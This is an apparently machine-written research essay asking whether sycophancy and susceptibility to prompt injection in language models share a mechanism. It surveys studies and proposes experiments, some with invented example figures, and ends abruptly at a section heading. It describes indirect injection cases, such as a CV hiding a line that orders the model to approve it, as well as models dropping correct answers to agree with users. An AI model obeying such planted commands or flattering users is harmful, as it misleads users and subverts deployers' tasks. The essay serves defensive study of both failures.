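# Testing whether sycophancy and susceptibility to prompt injection share a mechanism

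## The two behaviours and the explanations that compete

Research on sycophancy in large language models has been largely separate from research on prompt injection. A sycophantic model accommodates the user's beliefs or wishes too much, for example by agreeing with a false statement. In a prompt injection attack, someone places an instruction in text that the model processes, such as a web page or an email, and a susceptible model departs from its assigned task to follow the instruction.

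Sycophancy and susceptibility to prompt injection are superficially similar, since in both cases the model is influenced by text that it should have resisted. One hypothesis is that both come from a trained tendency to please whoever seems to be asking. If so, reducing one should help reduce the other, and a model that flatters its users is probably also vulnerable to prompt injection. But some competing hypotheses make nearly the same predictions, and there seems to be no direct test yet that measures both behaviours in the same models.

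### Sycophancy and the flip rate

A model shows factual sycophancy when it endorses a user's false claim that it would otherwise reject. For example, it might answer Canberra when a user asks for the capital of Australia, but Sydney when the user adds that they think it is Sydney. If the model answers Sydney in both cases, the error reflects a lack of knowledge rather than sycophancy.

Scoring therefore takes two steps. Researchers ask each question neutrally and keep the ones the model gets right, then ask those again with a wrong suggestion from the user and count how many answers change. If the model answers 200 questions correctly and abandons 60 of those answers after a wrong suggestion, its flip rate is 30%. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, build their tests this way from multiple-choice questions. The fictional user endorses the wrong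 option that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, rates most likely. The suggestion comes either in the opening prompt or as a challenge after the model being tested has answered.

The flip rate depends on small scoring choices. If 50 of the 60 abandoned answers went to the option the user named and 10 went to other wrong options, counting only those 50 gives a rate of 25%. Some answers also change when the model is asked again neutrally, without a suggestion. If 8 of the 200 do, the suggestion accounts for about 26 of the 30 percentage points. The flip rate also misses shifts too small to change the answer, which is why Shapira and colleagues also record the change in log-odds. If a model raises its probability for the wrong option from 5% to 40% but still favours the right one, its answer doesn't flip, but the log-odds of the wrong option rise by about 2.5 (using natural logs).

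Sycophancy can also vary with how the suggestion is worded. *SyPS* (2026), a framework for measuring prompt sensitivity, scores how often a model gives sycophantic answers under a neutral prompt separately from how much its behaviour varies when the same situation is presented with different social cues. Some models affirm the user regardless of framing, while others have a moderate baseline but their behaviour varies widely under emotional pressure or requests for validation. The sensitivity score may be more relevant than the baseline for a comparison with prompt injection, because an injection is itself a change in the prompt.

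### One word for several behaviours

Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean more than agreeing with a false claim. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by whether the model accommodates the user's position or the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. Forty-four of the papers cover open endorsement of a checkable error, as in the Sydney example. Twelve cover open praise of the user's abilities or work. Only one covers less open accommodation of the person, in which a model lowers its standards or shows deference without complimenting the user.

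The same team asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours. Nearly all of them (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they disagreed about which behaviours count as sycophancy. A single expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.184, where 1 would be perfect agreement, while the average across all 106 had a reliability of 0.960. They gave the highest rating to giving up a correct answer after the user pushes back, so the flip rate at least measures the central case.

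The disagreement affects any comparison across models. Ye and colleagues point out that the Gemini family ranks as the most sycophantic on SycEval, which tests whether models yield to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests social validation and acceptance of a user's framing. The correlation between injection rates and sycophancy could therefore be positive or negative depending on the benchmark used.

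Forms of sycophancy can conflict within one answer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who says they think they did something wrong. A model that replies that they did nothing wrong contradicts the user's stated belief, but also tells them what they hoped to hear. A test of agreement would score that reply as not sycophantic. Cheng and her co-authors call this social sycophancy, which they define as affirming the user's actions and self-image. It is arguably closer to the ordinary meaning of "pleasing" than changing an answer on a quiz is.

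Some evidence suggests that the differences extend to the model's internals. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three hypothesised modes of sycophancy across 948 situations of social pressure. A classifier that saw only the text of the replies identified the mode 57.8% of the time, whereas the model's internal representations separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onward. Perfect separation alone does not prove that the modes have separate mechanisms, since a model can represent a distinction without using it to produce its answer, but the paper also reports that the modes rely on different attention circuitry. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with overly positive feedback or with social validation.

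Researchers testing the link to prompt injection therefore have to specify which form of sycophancy they are measuring. Factual sycophancy is the practical choice because it has a ground truth and by far the most studies. However, a desire to please is least needed to explain this form. If a user names the wrong capital of Australia, the remark is a social signal, but a model could also agree because it treats the remark as evidence.

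### Prompt injection and the attack success rate

David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model to score whether a CV meets a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model follows that line as a command instead of assessing it as part of the CV. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something that the system later processes. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the conversation.

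Indirect prompt injection is the informative form for this question because a tendency to please the user does not readily explain it. If a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an attacker's instructions, pleasing the user means writing the summary, not following those instructions. In direct injection the attacker is the user, so the same tendency would trivially explain compliance.

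OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command", under which instructions from OpenAI, developers and users carry different levels of authority when they conflict. Text from tools and web pages is material for the task and has no authority. But as David C explains, the underlying model does not strictly separate instructions from data. It receives one stream of text and predicts the next piece, and it follows the rule only to the extent that training has taught it to.

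Researchers measure injection susceptibility as an attack success rate. If a model carries out 15 of 100 injected instructions, the rate is 15%. With only 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson's) is wide, from about 9% to 23%. For 60 flips in 200 questions, the interval is about 24% to 37%.

Carrying out an instruction also needs a definition. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) counts an attack as successful only when the response visibly and materially does what the injected text asked. Quoting the instruction, translating it, warning about it or refusing it does not count. A language model judges each case twice, independently, with a further pass where the judgements disagree or are unsure. The paper also separates three events, none of which guarantees the next: an injection is present in the text, the model recognises it as an injection, and the model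 obeys it.

A simpler criterion is whether the model drops its legitimate task and produces a marker word the attacker specified. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026), a study of how software inserts outside text into prompts, uses this test and adds a baseline with no injection. The marker never appeared in the baseline, so every success in the attack condition can be attributed to the injection. The baseline serves the same purpose as the neutral question in a sycophancy test.

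The attack success rate also depends on the scorer and the denominator. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection, a language-model judge marked 19.6% of attacks as successful on average, while a rule-based check marked 15.4%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a report on a public competition, divides successful attacks by all chats with a model, including those in which the competitor never submitted an attempt for judging. This gives a lower rate than dividing by submissions would.

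Measured susceptibility to prompt injection also depends on the strength of the attacks. The corpus that Gupta and Tembey used contains 2,000 attacks per model, of which 800 succeed against Qwen3.6-35B (40%) and 569 against Gemma-4-26B (28%). But 53 of the successes against Qwen and 234 of those against Gemma are stronger versions that the researchers substituted for attacks that had failed. Without those successes, the rates drop to about 37% and 17%, so the gap between two models can nearly double depending on how much effort went into the attacks. Gupta and Tembey wanted a difficult corpus for testing detectors and were not ranking models, so comparing these rates with sycophancy scores would be misleading.

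For these reasons, a test can check whether something that shifts one rate also shifts the other, but comparing the two rates directly is pointless. A model with a 30% flip rate and a 15% attack success rate is not twice as sycophantic as it is susceptible to prompt injection, because the first figure depends on how hard the quiz questions are and the second on how good the attacks are.

Some behaviour falls between the two. *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance* (2025) measures how often a plausible but wrong assertion leads agents, meaning models that can call external tools, to make unnecessary or harmful tool calls. This combines a trigger like that of a sycophancy test with an outcome like that of an injection test. Such measures could help connect the two literatures by removing one obvious difference between them, which is that sycophancy studies mostly score what a model says and injection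 studies mostly score what it does.

### How preference training could reward compliance from any source

After the initial training on text, developers commonly show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use the choices to fit a reward model, a second network that gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and then train the language model to favour high-scoring responses. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how this process, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), changes how often a model agrees with users. In the idealised case, the new probability of a response is proportional to the old one times $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly the training favours high scores. If the original model endorses a user's mistake 20% of the time, every endorsing answer scores one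 point above every correcting answer, and $\beta$ is 1, then the odds of endorsement rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 2.72 = 0.68, a probability of about 40%. If the original model endorses the mistake only 1% of the time, the same training raises that to only 2.7%. RLHF therefore amplifies sycophancy only when the reward is biased towards agreement and the original model already has some tendency to agree.

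The bias seems real but far from universal. The same researchers took prompts containing a user's mistake, generated 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it for each prompt, and scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and the correcting answers scored higher for the rest. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, Cheng and colleagues also found that people rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones.

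This training signal does not record why the agreeable answer won. In ordinary preference data, the person asking is nearly always the user. A model would therefore earn about the same reward whether it learned to satisfy the user, to satisfy whoever appears to be making a request, or to follow the latest request in the text. Only examples in which an unauthorised source makes a request can separate these policies. If such examples are scarce, training does little to favour one policy over the others, and so could reward compliance regardless of the request's source.

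This explanation is a conjecture, and it has a weakness. A rater who noticed that a model had obeyed instructions in a web page instead of writing the requested summary would presumably mark the answer down. The reward for obeying injections would then have to generalise from other prompts, despite any direct evidence against it in the data. One could test this by writing pairs of answers to prompts that contain an injection, one answer obeying it and one ignoring it, and checking which the same public reward models score higher. This test is a proposal, since the reward measurements above concern only users' mistaken beliefs.

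Where raters do favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues offer two possible reasons in the RLHF paper. The rater may like an answer that sounds supportive, or may share the user's misconception and mark the agreeing answer as correct. In the second case, the model would learn to repeat common errors, which would not make it more likely to obey a command in a CV.

### A shared cause is not a shared mechanism

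A finding that preference training raises both the flip rate and the attack success rate would establish a shared training cause, but not a shared mechanism, meaning internal components that causally support both behaviours. The same training run could strengthen one set of weights that pulls answers towards a user's stated belief and a different set that selects which sentence in the context to treat as the task. Conversely, both behaviours could rely on common machinery for using context that the model acquired before any human rated its answers, in which case preference training would be irrelevant.

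Whether sycophancy and susceptibility to prompt injection share a mechanism or only a cause affects how to fix them. If they share only a cause, better preference data could reduce both, but disabling the components behind sycophancy would not change susceptibility to injection. If they share a mechanism, an intervention designed for one should also change the other. Evidence about training stages therefore bears mainly on the cause, while evidence from interventions inside a model bears mainly on the mechanism.

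Finding a similar internal pattern in both behaviours does not establish that they share a mechanism. Shapira and colleagues note in the paper on in-context updating that a representation can predict a behaviour without helping to produce it, and that components associated with two behaviours need not support them in the same way. Everything a model does shares a mechanism in the trivial sense that the same layers process all of the text, so a useful claim has to be narrower. It should state that disabling particular components reduces both behaviours and leaves unrelated abilities roughly intact. The answer will probably not be a simple yes or no, because two behaviours can share only some of their supporting components.

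### Five explanations

According to the approval-seeking hypothesis, which motivates this inquiry, a model has learned from ratings to produce what the apparent requester would like. This easily explains sycophancy. It also fits most specialists' view of the role of training, since 88.7% of the experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed agreed that RLHF or preference learning is the primary cause of sycophancy. However, the survey measured opinion, and only about sycophancy.

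Approval-seeking does not easily explain prompt injection. If a user asks for a summary of a web page and the model obeys a command in the page instead, it has not pleased the user. On its face, a strong drive for the user's approval should make a model *more* resistant to indirect injection. Approval-seeking explains injection only if the model treats the injected text as coming from someone to please, either because it mistakes the text for the user's or because its training has generalised to anyone who makes a request. Any test of the hypothesis has to check that assumption separately.

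Instruction-following strength is a less interesting explanation, but it may be more likely to mislead a careless study. A model that is very good at carrying out legitimate instructions may also be very ready to carry out illegitimate ones. In at least one model series, *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) found the highest attack success rates in the model that was best at following instructions. The same explanation could cover sycophancy if the model treats "I think it's Sydney" as an indirect request to answer "Sydney". But many sycophancy prompts contain no request beyond the question itself, and some add that the user is really not sure. If instruction-following explains sycophancy, such prompts should have much less effect than an outright demand.

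According to the in-context updating account, models revise their answers in light of information in the prompt, whoever supplies it, rather than to please the user. This is usually a good thing. Shapira and colleagues argue that factual sycophancy occurs when this process gives a user's bare assertion too much weight, and part of their evidence is that models also defer to false claims from other sources. The account is harder to extend to injection. Unlike a claim about Australia, a command to approve a CV bears on what to do rather than what is true, and the paper's experiments planted only claims. Treating a command as evidence about what the task is, on which the model then updates, is coherent but requires a much broader sense of "updating". The account therefore fits injections that supply false information better than those that issue orders.

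In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) propose that a model misreads who produced a piece of text because it judges by how the text sounds more than by its label, and so gives a command on a web page the authority of a user. They distinguish role confusion from cases where a model identifies the source correctly and obeys anyway, although the two failures look identical from outside. The second possibility is worth taking seriously. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment on a small model, Qwen3-8B, in which an internal probe had flagged 634 turns containing an injection. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

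Role confusion does not obviously explain sycophancy. When a user says "I think it's Sydney", the words really do come from the user, so the model makes no mistake in attributing them to the user. Role confusion could still explain sycophancy if the model mistakes the user's assertion for its own conclusion and therefore stops checking it. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by looking at how the model represents the user's claim.

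The last possibility is that the causes are unrelated. Sycophancy might come from biased ratings, and susceptibility to injection from an architecture that has no boundary between instructions and data. The two would then resemble each other only because both can be described as the model giving in. This is the natural null hypothesis, but it is hard to confirm, because a failure to find a link may only mean that the study was too small. A study that reports no link should therefore also report the smallest link it could have detected.

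### What each explanation predicts

The table assumes that each explanation accounts for both behaviours, except role confusion, which it takes as its main proponents state it. The entries are inferences from the explanations, not results. "Speaker" means the apparent source of a fixed piece of text, and "audience" means whoever will see the model's answer. A direction is a vector in the model's internal activations that is associated with some behaviour, and "steering" means adding or subtracting a direction while the model runs.

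| Explanation | The speaker changes | The audience changes | Across training stages | Under steering | One behaviour goes down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-seeking | Claims and commands both gain force when they seem to come from someone whose approval counts | Both behaviours weaken when that person cannot see the answer | Both rise with preference training | A direction for pleasing people moves both | The other falls too; legitimate instruction-following holds up |
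| Instruction-following strength | Force depends on whether the text reads as an instruction and whether the source may give one | Little change | Both rise as soon as the model learns to follow instructions | A direction for compliance moves both, and obedience to legitimate requests with them | The other falls, and so does legitimate instruction-following |
| In-context updating | Force follows the apparent reliability of the source, so an expert outweighs the user | Little change | Much of the effect exists before preference training | A sycophancy direction also changes responses to experts and documents | Injections that supply false information weaken more than bare commands; useful corrections weaken too |
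| Role confusion | Injected commands gain force when they sound like the user; no special prediction for sycophancy | Little change | Injection follows how well training teaches the model to tell sources apart | Making injected text register as tool output reduces injection only | Better recognition of sources cuts injection and leaves sycophancy alone |
| Unrelated causes | Each behaviour has its own pattern | Any effect on one says nothing about the other | The two curves need not resemble each other | Each direction moves its own behaviour | The other stays put |

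The final column is not enough to tell all five explanations apart, because three of the rows predict that when sycophancy falls, at least some injections also stop working. To distinguish those three, a study also needs to measure how well the model still follows legitimate instructions and how readily it still accepts a good correction from a reliable source. A treatment that makes a model resist all instructions and corrections would lower both the flip rate and the attack success rate, and a study that measured only those two would mistake this for support for the approval-seeking explanation.

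The audience column is the most specific to approval-seeking. It relies on a distinction Shapira and colleagues draw between the user as a source of claims and the user as the audience whose approval models learn to win in training. The other explanations involve only the user's role as a source. For injection, the relevant audience is less obvious, since the author of a web page normally never sees the answer. That alone counts somewhat against the approval account, unless the model has mistaken the author for the user.

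A low attack success rate can also mislead. In the role-confusion paper, Ye and colleagues distinguish a model that resists an injection because it perceives the text as outside data from one that has memorised what common attacks look like. Training that teaches a model to memorise attacks could push the measured rate close to zero without changing whatever made the model compliant. If its sycophancy then stayed high, the two behaviours would appear unrelated only because the model had learned to recognise common attacks. Testing with unfamiliar attacks is the obvious safeguard.

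The explanations can also be combined, and the most plausible version of the original hypothesis is probably one in which the model mistakes the injected text for the user's and then tries to please the user. The objection is that once the model has made that mistake, ordinary instruction-following would be enough to explain why it obeys, even if it isn't seeking approval. A proposed experiment could separate the two explanations by varying both whether the injected text reads like the user's own words and whether the model is told that the user will never see its output. Suppose injected commands succeed 5% of the time when they read like web text and 40% when they read like the user's words. If the model obeys to win approval, the 40% should drop when it is told that the user won't see the output. If the rate stays at 40%, the model has confused the speaker and is simply following instructions.

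## Experiments that change only who is speaking

One way to test the approval-seeking hypothesis is to keep a false claim the same and change who makes it. A user asks for the capital of Australia and adds "I think it's Sydney" in one version, "a friend thinks it's Sydney" in a second, and "a textbook says Sydney" in a third. The user's own opinion should change the most answers if the model is mainly seeking the user's approval, whereas the textbook should change the most if the model treats the remark as evidence.

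This design also avoids a problem with flip rates. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that a flip rate depends on both how far a claim moves a model and how firmly the model held its answer. That makes flip rates hard to compare between models. Here, the same model answers the same questions whoever makes the claim, so its initial confidence doesn't vary.

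Keeping the rest of the prompt constant is difficult because even the position of a claim can matter. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), moving an authority's wrong claim from before the question to after it, with identical wording, made all five models defer more often, by at least 2.6 percentage points. A study that put the user's opinion before the question and a tool's result after it would therefore exaggerate the tool's influence.

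### The same claim from a friend, an expert or a tool

Shapira and colleagues ran this experiment on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, using MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They took questions that a model answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. The sentence attributed that option to the user, someone without credentials (such as a friend), an expert, a reference work, or several independent sources that agreed. In one other condition, the researchers made the model call a lookup tool, which returned the wrong option.

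Every type of source changed some answers. Credible sources changed far more than the user did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the model simply wanted to please the user. But the user had more influence than the friend. Neither has any stated expertise, so something about being the user adds influence, and approval-seeking could explain that smaller effect.

The researchers also varied the source's stated accuracy between 20%, 50% and 90%, and the models followed it more often as the figure rose. Some of this deference may be reasonable. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 90% and a particular wrong option 5%, odds of 18 to 1, and the source endorses the wrong one. On a question with ten options, a source that is right 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly multiplies the odds of the option it endorses by 0.9 / (0.1/9) = 81, so by Bayes' rule the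 model should switch. A source that is right 50% of the time multiplies them by only 9, so the model should keep its answer.

But errors are rarely spread evenly, and these experiments used wrong options that another model was prone to choose. If half of the 90% source's errors would be this option, its endorsement multiplies the odds that the option is correct by 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, and the model should be undecided. So it is hard to say how much of the deference to credible sources was excessive. The comparison shows only that the models respond to credibility in roughly the right direction.

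The lookup tool was among the most influential sources, but most models shifted nearly as much when the user merely reported that a tool had returned the answer. The effect came mostly from the answer seeming to be a lookup result, and only partly from its arriving through the tool channel. This is slightly worrying for prompt injection, because a model is easier to fool if it judges text by its stated source rather than its actual source.

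Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, describe the effect of a source with an equation that separates two ways in which it can change an answer. Let $q$ be the model's probabilities before it sees a suggested answer $v$, and $p$ its probabilities afterwards. For any other answer $y$,

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(y)} = w\,\log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)} + \phi .$$

Here $\phi$ is the push towards the suggested answer and $w$ is how much of its original preference the model keeps. An ideal Bayesian would have $w = 1$. In nine models doing arithmetic, Kawada and Kellis measured $w$ between 0.20 and 0.65, and it was larger when a user stated the value than when a tool returned it. As an invented example, suppose the original log-odds of the wrong answer are −3 and the push is 1.5. If the model keeps 60% of its preference, the result is −0.3 and it still favours the right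 answer. If it keeps 30%, the result is +0.6 and it favours the wrong one. A tool can therefore sway the model more than a user does, even if its push is no larger, because the model keeps less of its original preference.

Their results also complicate the idea that models are simply weighing evidence. On logic problems, models that correctly rejected an answer when asked to check it went on to adopt the same answer 93 to 100% of the time when it was presented as a suggestion. This isn't sensible updating, since the models could tell that the answer was wrong, and it doesn't require a person for the model to please.

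In other experiments, too, models usually defer more to credible sources than to users. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, let models answer trivia questions in their own words instead of choosing from options. A note that a "verified source" supported a wrong answer flipped 45–88% of correct answers in seven of eight models. In most of those seven, the note had a larger effect than a user who claimed to be a domain expert. OLMo-2 responded about equally to both, and Gemini-3.1-Pro didn't get worse with either. The user was only "pretty sure", while the source was "verified", so some of the gap could come from the difference in stated confidence.

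The instructions can also inflate the effect of a source by drawing attention to it. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested how the sources attributed to two conflicting facts affect which fact models prefer. When the instructions no longer mentioned sources, almost all the models still preferred institutional sources, but less strongly.

### When the user and the source disagree

Most of these comparisons have a confound, because the user mentions the professor or the textbook in all of them except the real tool call. Someone who writes "a professor says the answer is B" may well be leaning towards B, so sycophancy could lead a model to choose it. The professor's claim might then work partly as a stronger hint about what the user wants to hear.

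Shapira and colleagues largely closed this loophole by having the user disagree with the source. In one prompt, a university professor says the answer is one wrong option and the user says they believe it is another. The researchers swapped which option each party endorsed and which statement came first, so neither the appeal of a particular option nor the order of the statements could decide the outcome. When the models changed their answers, they sided with the more trustworthy source more often than with the user, often by a large margin.

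This is better evidence against approval-seeking than the single-source experiments, because following the professor means openly contradicting the user. Approval could still matter somewhat. The result counts only cases in which the model abandoned the right answer, and a weak pull towards the user could be outweighed by a stronger pull towards the professor. A model might also have learned that users like hearing what experts think, even when the experts disagree with them. But this version of the hypothesis is hard to distinguish from aiming for a correct answer, and it no longer predicts sycophancy very well.

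### Hiding the answer from the user

If models are sycophantic because they seek approval, they should also be less sycophantic when the user will never see the answer. Shapira and colleagues tested this by telling models in one condition that the user would see the answer and could respond, and in the other that only an independent grader would see it. They told models in both conditions that the score depended only on factual correctness.

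The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions. The models might have ignored the information about the audience, so the researchers checked whether they understood it. They asked the models who would receive the answer and what determined the score, then gave them a small decision task. In one version, choosing RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while SAFE always earned 0.4, so the best choice depended on the audience. Other versions made SAFE the best choice in both conditions, to catch models that picked RELAY whenever the user received the response. The checks confirmed that the models could use the information when it was relevant.

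Hiding the answer did not reduce sycophancy, which is evidence against approval-seeking for its own sake. There is also evidence against approval-seeking only as a means to a higher score, because sycophancy persisted even though the instructions said that only correctness counted.

A defender of the hypothesis could reply that sycophancy is a habit. Preference training might have rewarded agreement so often that the model now agrees regardless of who will see its answer. In training, a user or rater nearly always saw the answer, so the model had little opportunity to learn that agreement is pointless without one. The model might also interpret the statement about the private grader correctly without treating it as true.

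The reply is plausible, but it changes the hypothesis considerably. Approval would explain why the model acquired the behaviour, but not what the model is doing now. Unless the habit is specific to users, it is hard to distinguish from a general tendency to give claims in the prompt too much weight. The best behavioural evidence for a user-specific habit is that the user's claims influence the model more than the friend's do, but this difference could come from something other than preference training.

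The audience test is also worth repeating on a task where a model might more plausibly try to please someone. The models had to reply with a single letter, which leaves little room for tact. Researchers could instead ask for feedback on a user's poem and tell the model that either the poet or only an editor will read the feedback. If the model gave less praise when only the editor would read it, approval-seeking could be important for social sycophancy even if it explains little of factual sycophancy.

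### How much extra weight the user gets

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compares how models respond to a user's opinion and to an ordinary third party's. Models gave probabilities with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third party's opinion, and with the same opinion in the first person ("I believe"). The tasks were predicting how conversations would end and judging whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable. The change in probability when a third party's opinion is added estimates the effect of the opinion as information, and any further change when the opinion is in the first person is the extra effect of its being the user's.

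The table gives these shifts in log-odds for direct requests for a probability, before any calibration. Starting from 50%, a shift of 0.075 raises the probability to about 52%, and a shift of 0.624 raises it to about 65%.

| Model | Shift from a third party's opinion | Further shift when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 |
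| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.183 | 0.201 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.264 | 0.351 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | −0.079 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | −0.042 | 1.163 |

The extra user effect was statistically significant in all six models, but its share of the total varies widely. For GPT-4o mini, most of what a simple test would measure as sycophancy also occurs when the opinion comes from a third party. The two Llama models barely respond to a third party's opinion but respond strongly to the user's. The exact split also depends on the method used to elicit probabilities. Averaging five samples per question changed the figures for the 1B Llama model to 0.170 and 0.350.

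The further shift is an imperfect measure of sycophancy. Mentioning only one person's opinion may hint that the user agrees with it, as Atwell and colleagues acknowledge, and some of the user's effect would then be counted as the third party's. On moral questions, a model might also reasonably give more weight to the person it is advising than to a stranger. Neither problem easily explains the largest gaps, and the pattern in the 3B Llama model remained when "believes" was changed to "thinks" or "is pretty sure".

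One of their training experiments shows why it helps to measure both shifts. They fine-tuned the 1B Llama model on its own probability estimates that best fit Bayes' rule. The extra user effect fell from 1.163 to 0.120, but the third-party effect rose from −0.042 to 0.657. If they had measured only the extra user effect, the training would have looked like a near-complete cure, even though the model had started deferring to third parties.

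In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that stating an opinion in the first person increases sycophancy. They gave seven models a professor's wrong opinion, either as the user's own ("I am a professor...") or as someone else's. The first-person version raised the sycophancy rate in every model, by 13.6% on average. The user's claimed level of expertise changed the rate by only 4.4% at most in any model.

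This study and the one that found professors outweigh users agree that an opinion is more persuasive when it is the user's than when it comes from someone else with the same credentials. They disagree about whether credentials can overcome that advantage, most likely because they tested different models. Wang and colleagues used models with around 7 billion parameters and found that their internal representations barely distinguished beginners from professors, which left the models little basis for deferring to expertise. Shapira and colleagues tested much more capable systems, which evidently do make that distinction.

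Two of the older models, OPT and Pythia, learned only to predict text, without preference training, yet they too followed first-person opinions more. In those models, the extra weight given to the user's opinion can't come from learning to win good ratings. It may come from patterns in ordinary writing or from a tendency to copy a nearby answer. The study also counted questions that a model would have got wrong anyway, so its rates partly reflect the models' lack of knowledge.

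### Claims are not commands

All these experiments vary who makes a *claim*, whereas a typical prompt injection is a *command*. A source that deserves more trust about facts doesn't necessarily deserve more obedience, so the finding that models give more weight to claims from tools than from users is weak evidence about whether they will follow commands in tool output.

*Imperative Interference* (2026) draws on speech act theory, the philosophical study of what people do by saying things. A speaker who says "Do X" exercises authority over the listener, while one who says "X is the case" presents themselves as a source of knowledge. A model could handle the two kinds of sentence very differently even when they arrive through the same channel and would lead to the same action.

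Some evidence from attacks on agents suggests that wording planted text as a command affects whether the attack succeeds, though not always in the same direction. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), planted text worded as an explicit request succeeded 97.5% of the time against GPT-5.4, compared with 2.5% for text worded as a note. *ClawSafety* (2026) describes three cases, far too few to generalise from, in which an agent's defences reacted to commands in outside content but missed a plain factual statement. Commands could plausibly be both more effective against models that don't screen for them and easier to detect for models that do.

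### A proposed two-by-two experiment

Researchers could connect the two kinds of study by varying both the source of a wrong answer and whether it comes as a claim or a command. The user asks a multiple-choice question, and either the user's message or a tool result includes the claim "the answer is B" or the command "answer B", where B is wrong. Researchers then measure how often the model answers B. *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance* already compares claims from users and tools in agents, but no published study seems to have run all four combinations with the same content and outcome measure. All the numbers below are invented.

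| | From the user | From a tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 30% (factual sycophancy) | 50% (ordinary use of context) |
| Command | 90% (ordinary obedience) | 20% (prompt injection) |

Sycophancy and prompt injection differ in both the source and the type of sentence. A study that measures only those two can't show which difference matters, so it also needs the other two combinations of source and sentence type as controls.

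In this example, moving a claim from the user to the tool raises its log-odds of success by 0.85. If moving a command had the same effect, the tool's commands would succeed about 95% of the time. They succeed only 20% of the time, which is 4.4 lower in log-odds. That gap measures how strongly the model discounts commands because they come from a tool. Another model could have the same 30% sycophancy rate but no such discount, and would then follow almost all injected commands. We can therefore infer very little about injection susceptibility from a single sycophancy rate, even if the two behaviours share some of their causes.

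A better test would change how much weight the model gives to approval and check which cells change. For example, the researchers could add a system prompt telling the model that people must like its answers, and compare it with an equally long prompt about formatting. If the approval prompt raised sycophancy from 30% to 50%, the following results would have quite different explanations.

| Result of the approval prompt | User's claim | Tool's command | User's command | Tool's claim |
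|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prompt | 30% | 20% | 90% | 50% |
| Approval-seeking supports both behaviours | 50% | 35% | 91% | 50% |
| The model defers more to everything | 50% | 35% | 96% | 70% |
| Approval-seeking affects only sycophancy | 50% | 20% | 90% | 50% |

Sycophancy and injection rise by the same amount in the second and third rows, which differ mainly in whether the model also becomes more willing to accept claims from tools. Shapira and colleagues found that anti-sycophancy prompts reduced deference to credible sources as well as to users, so the third row is a realistic possibility.

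Checking the controls would also take more data than detecting the main effect. With independent samples, about 140 questions per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in injection from 20% to 35%. The same chance of detecting a rise in the tool-claim cell from 50% to 55% would require nearly 1,600 questions per condition. Using the same questions in every condition should reduce these numbers, but with only 140 questions, researchers could easily miss a change in the control and conclude that approval-seeking alone was responsible.

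In each of the four cells, the test sentence should appear equally often before and after the question. In half the trials, the software could run the tool before the user's question arrives. Every conversation should include a tool result, with neutral filler of similar length wherever the test sentence is absent. The researchers would also need the usual baseline with no endorsement.

A harder problem is that "answer B" can also be read as a claim that B is correct. A model might comply because it treats the tool's output as reliable evidence, which would be a mistake about evidence rather than authority. Researchers could add a version that says "reply with B, whatever the correct answer is". This wording gives no reason to believe B, so a model that complies is following an instruction. If models followed the tool much less often with this wording, many of the apparent injections would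 have been ordinary deference to a source.

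## Correlations across models and the problem of instruction-following strength

Another way to look for a link is to score many models on both behaviours and check whether the more sycophantic ones are also more susceptible to prompt injection. If approval-seeking causes both behaviours and some models have more of it than others, the two scores should be correlated. This test needs no access to a model's internals. However, the scores could also be correlated because some models are better at following instructions. There are also too few independently trained models to detect anything but a strong correlation.

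Without a dataset that covers both behaviours, the closest data are about agents that receive bad advice from either a user or a tool.

### Eleven tool-calling models

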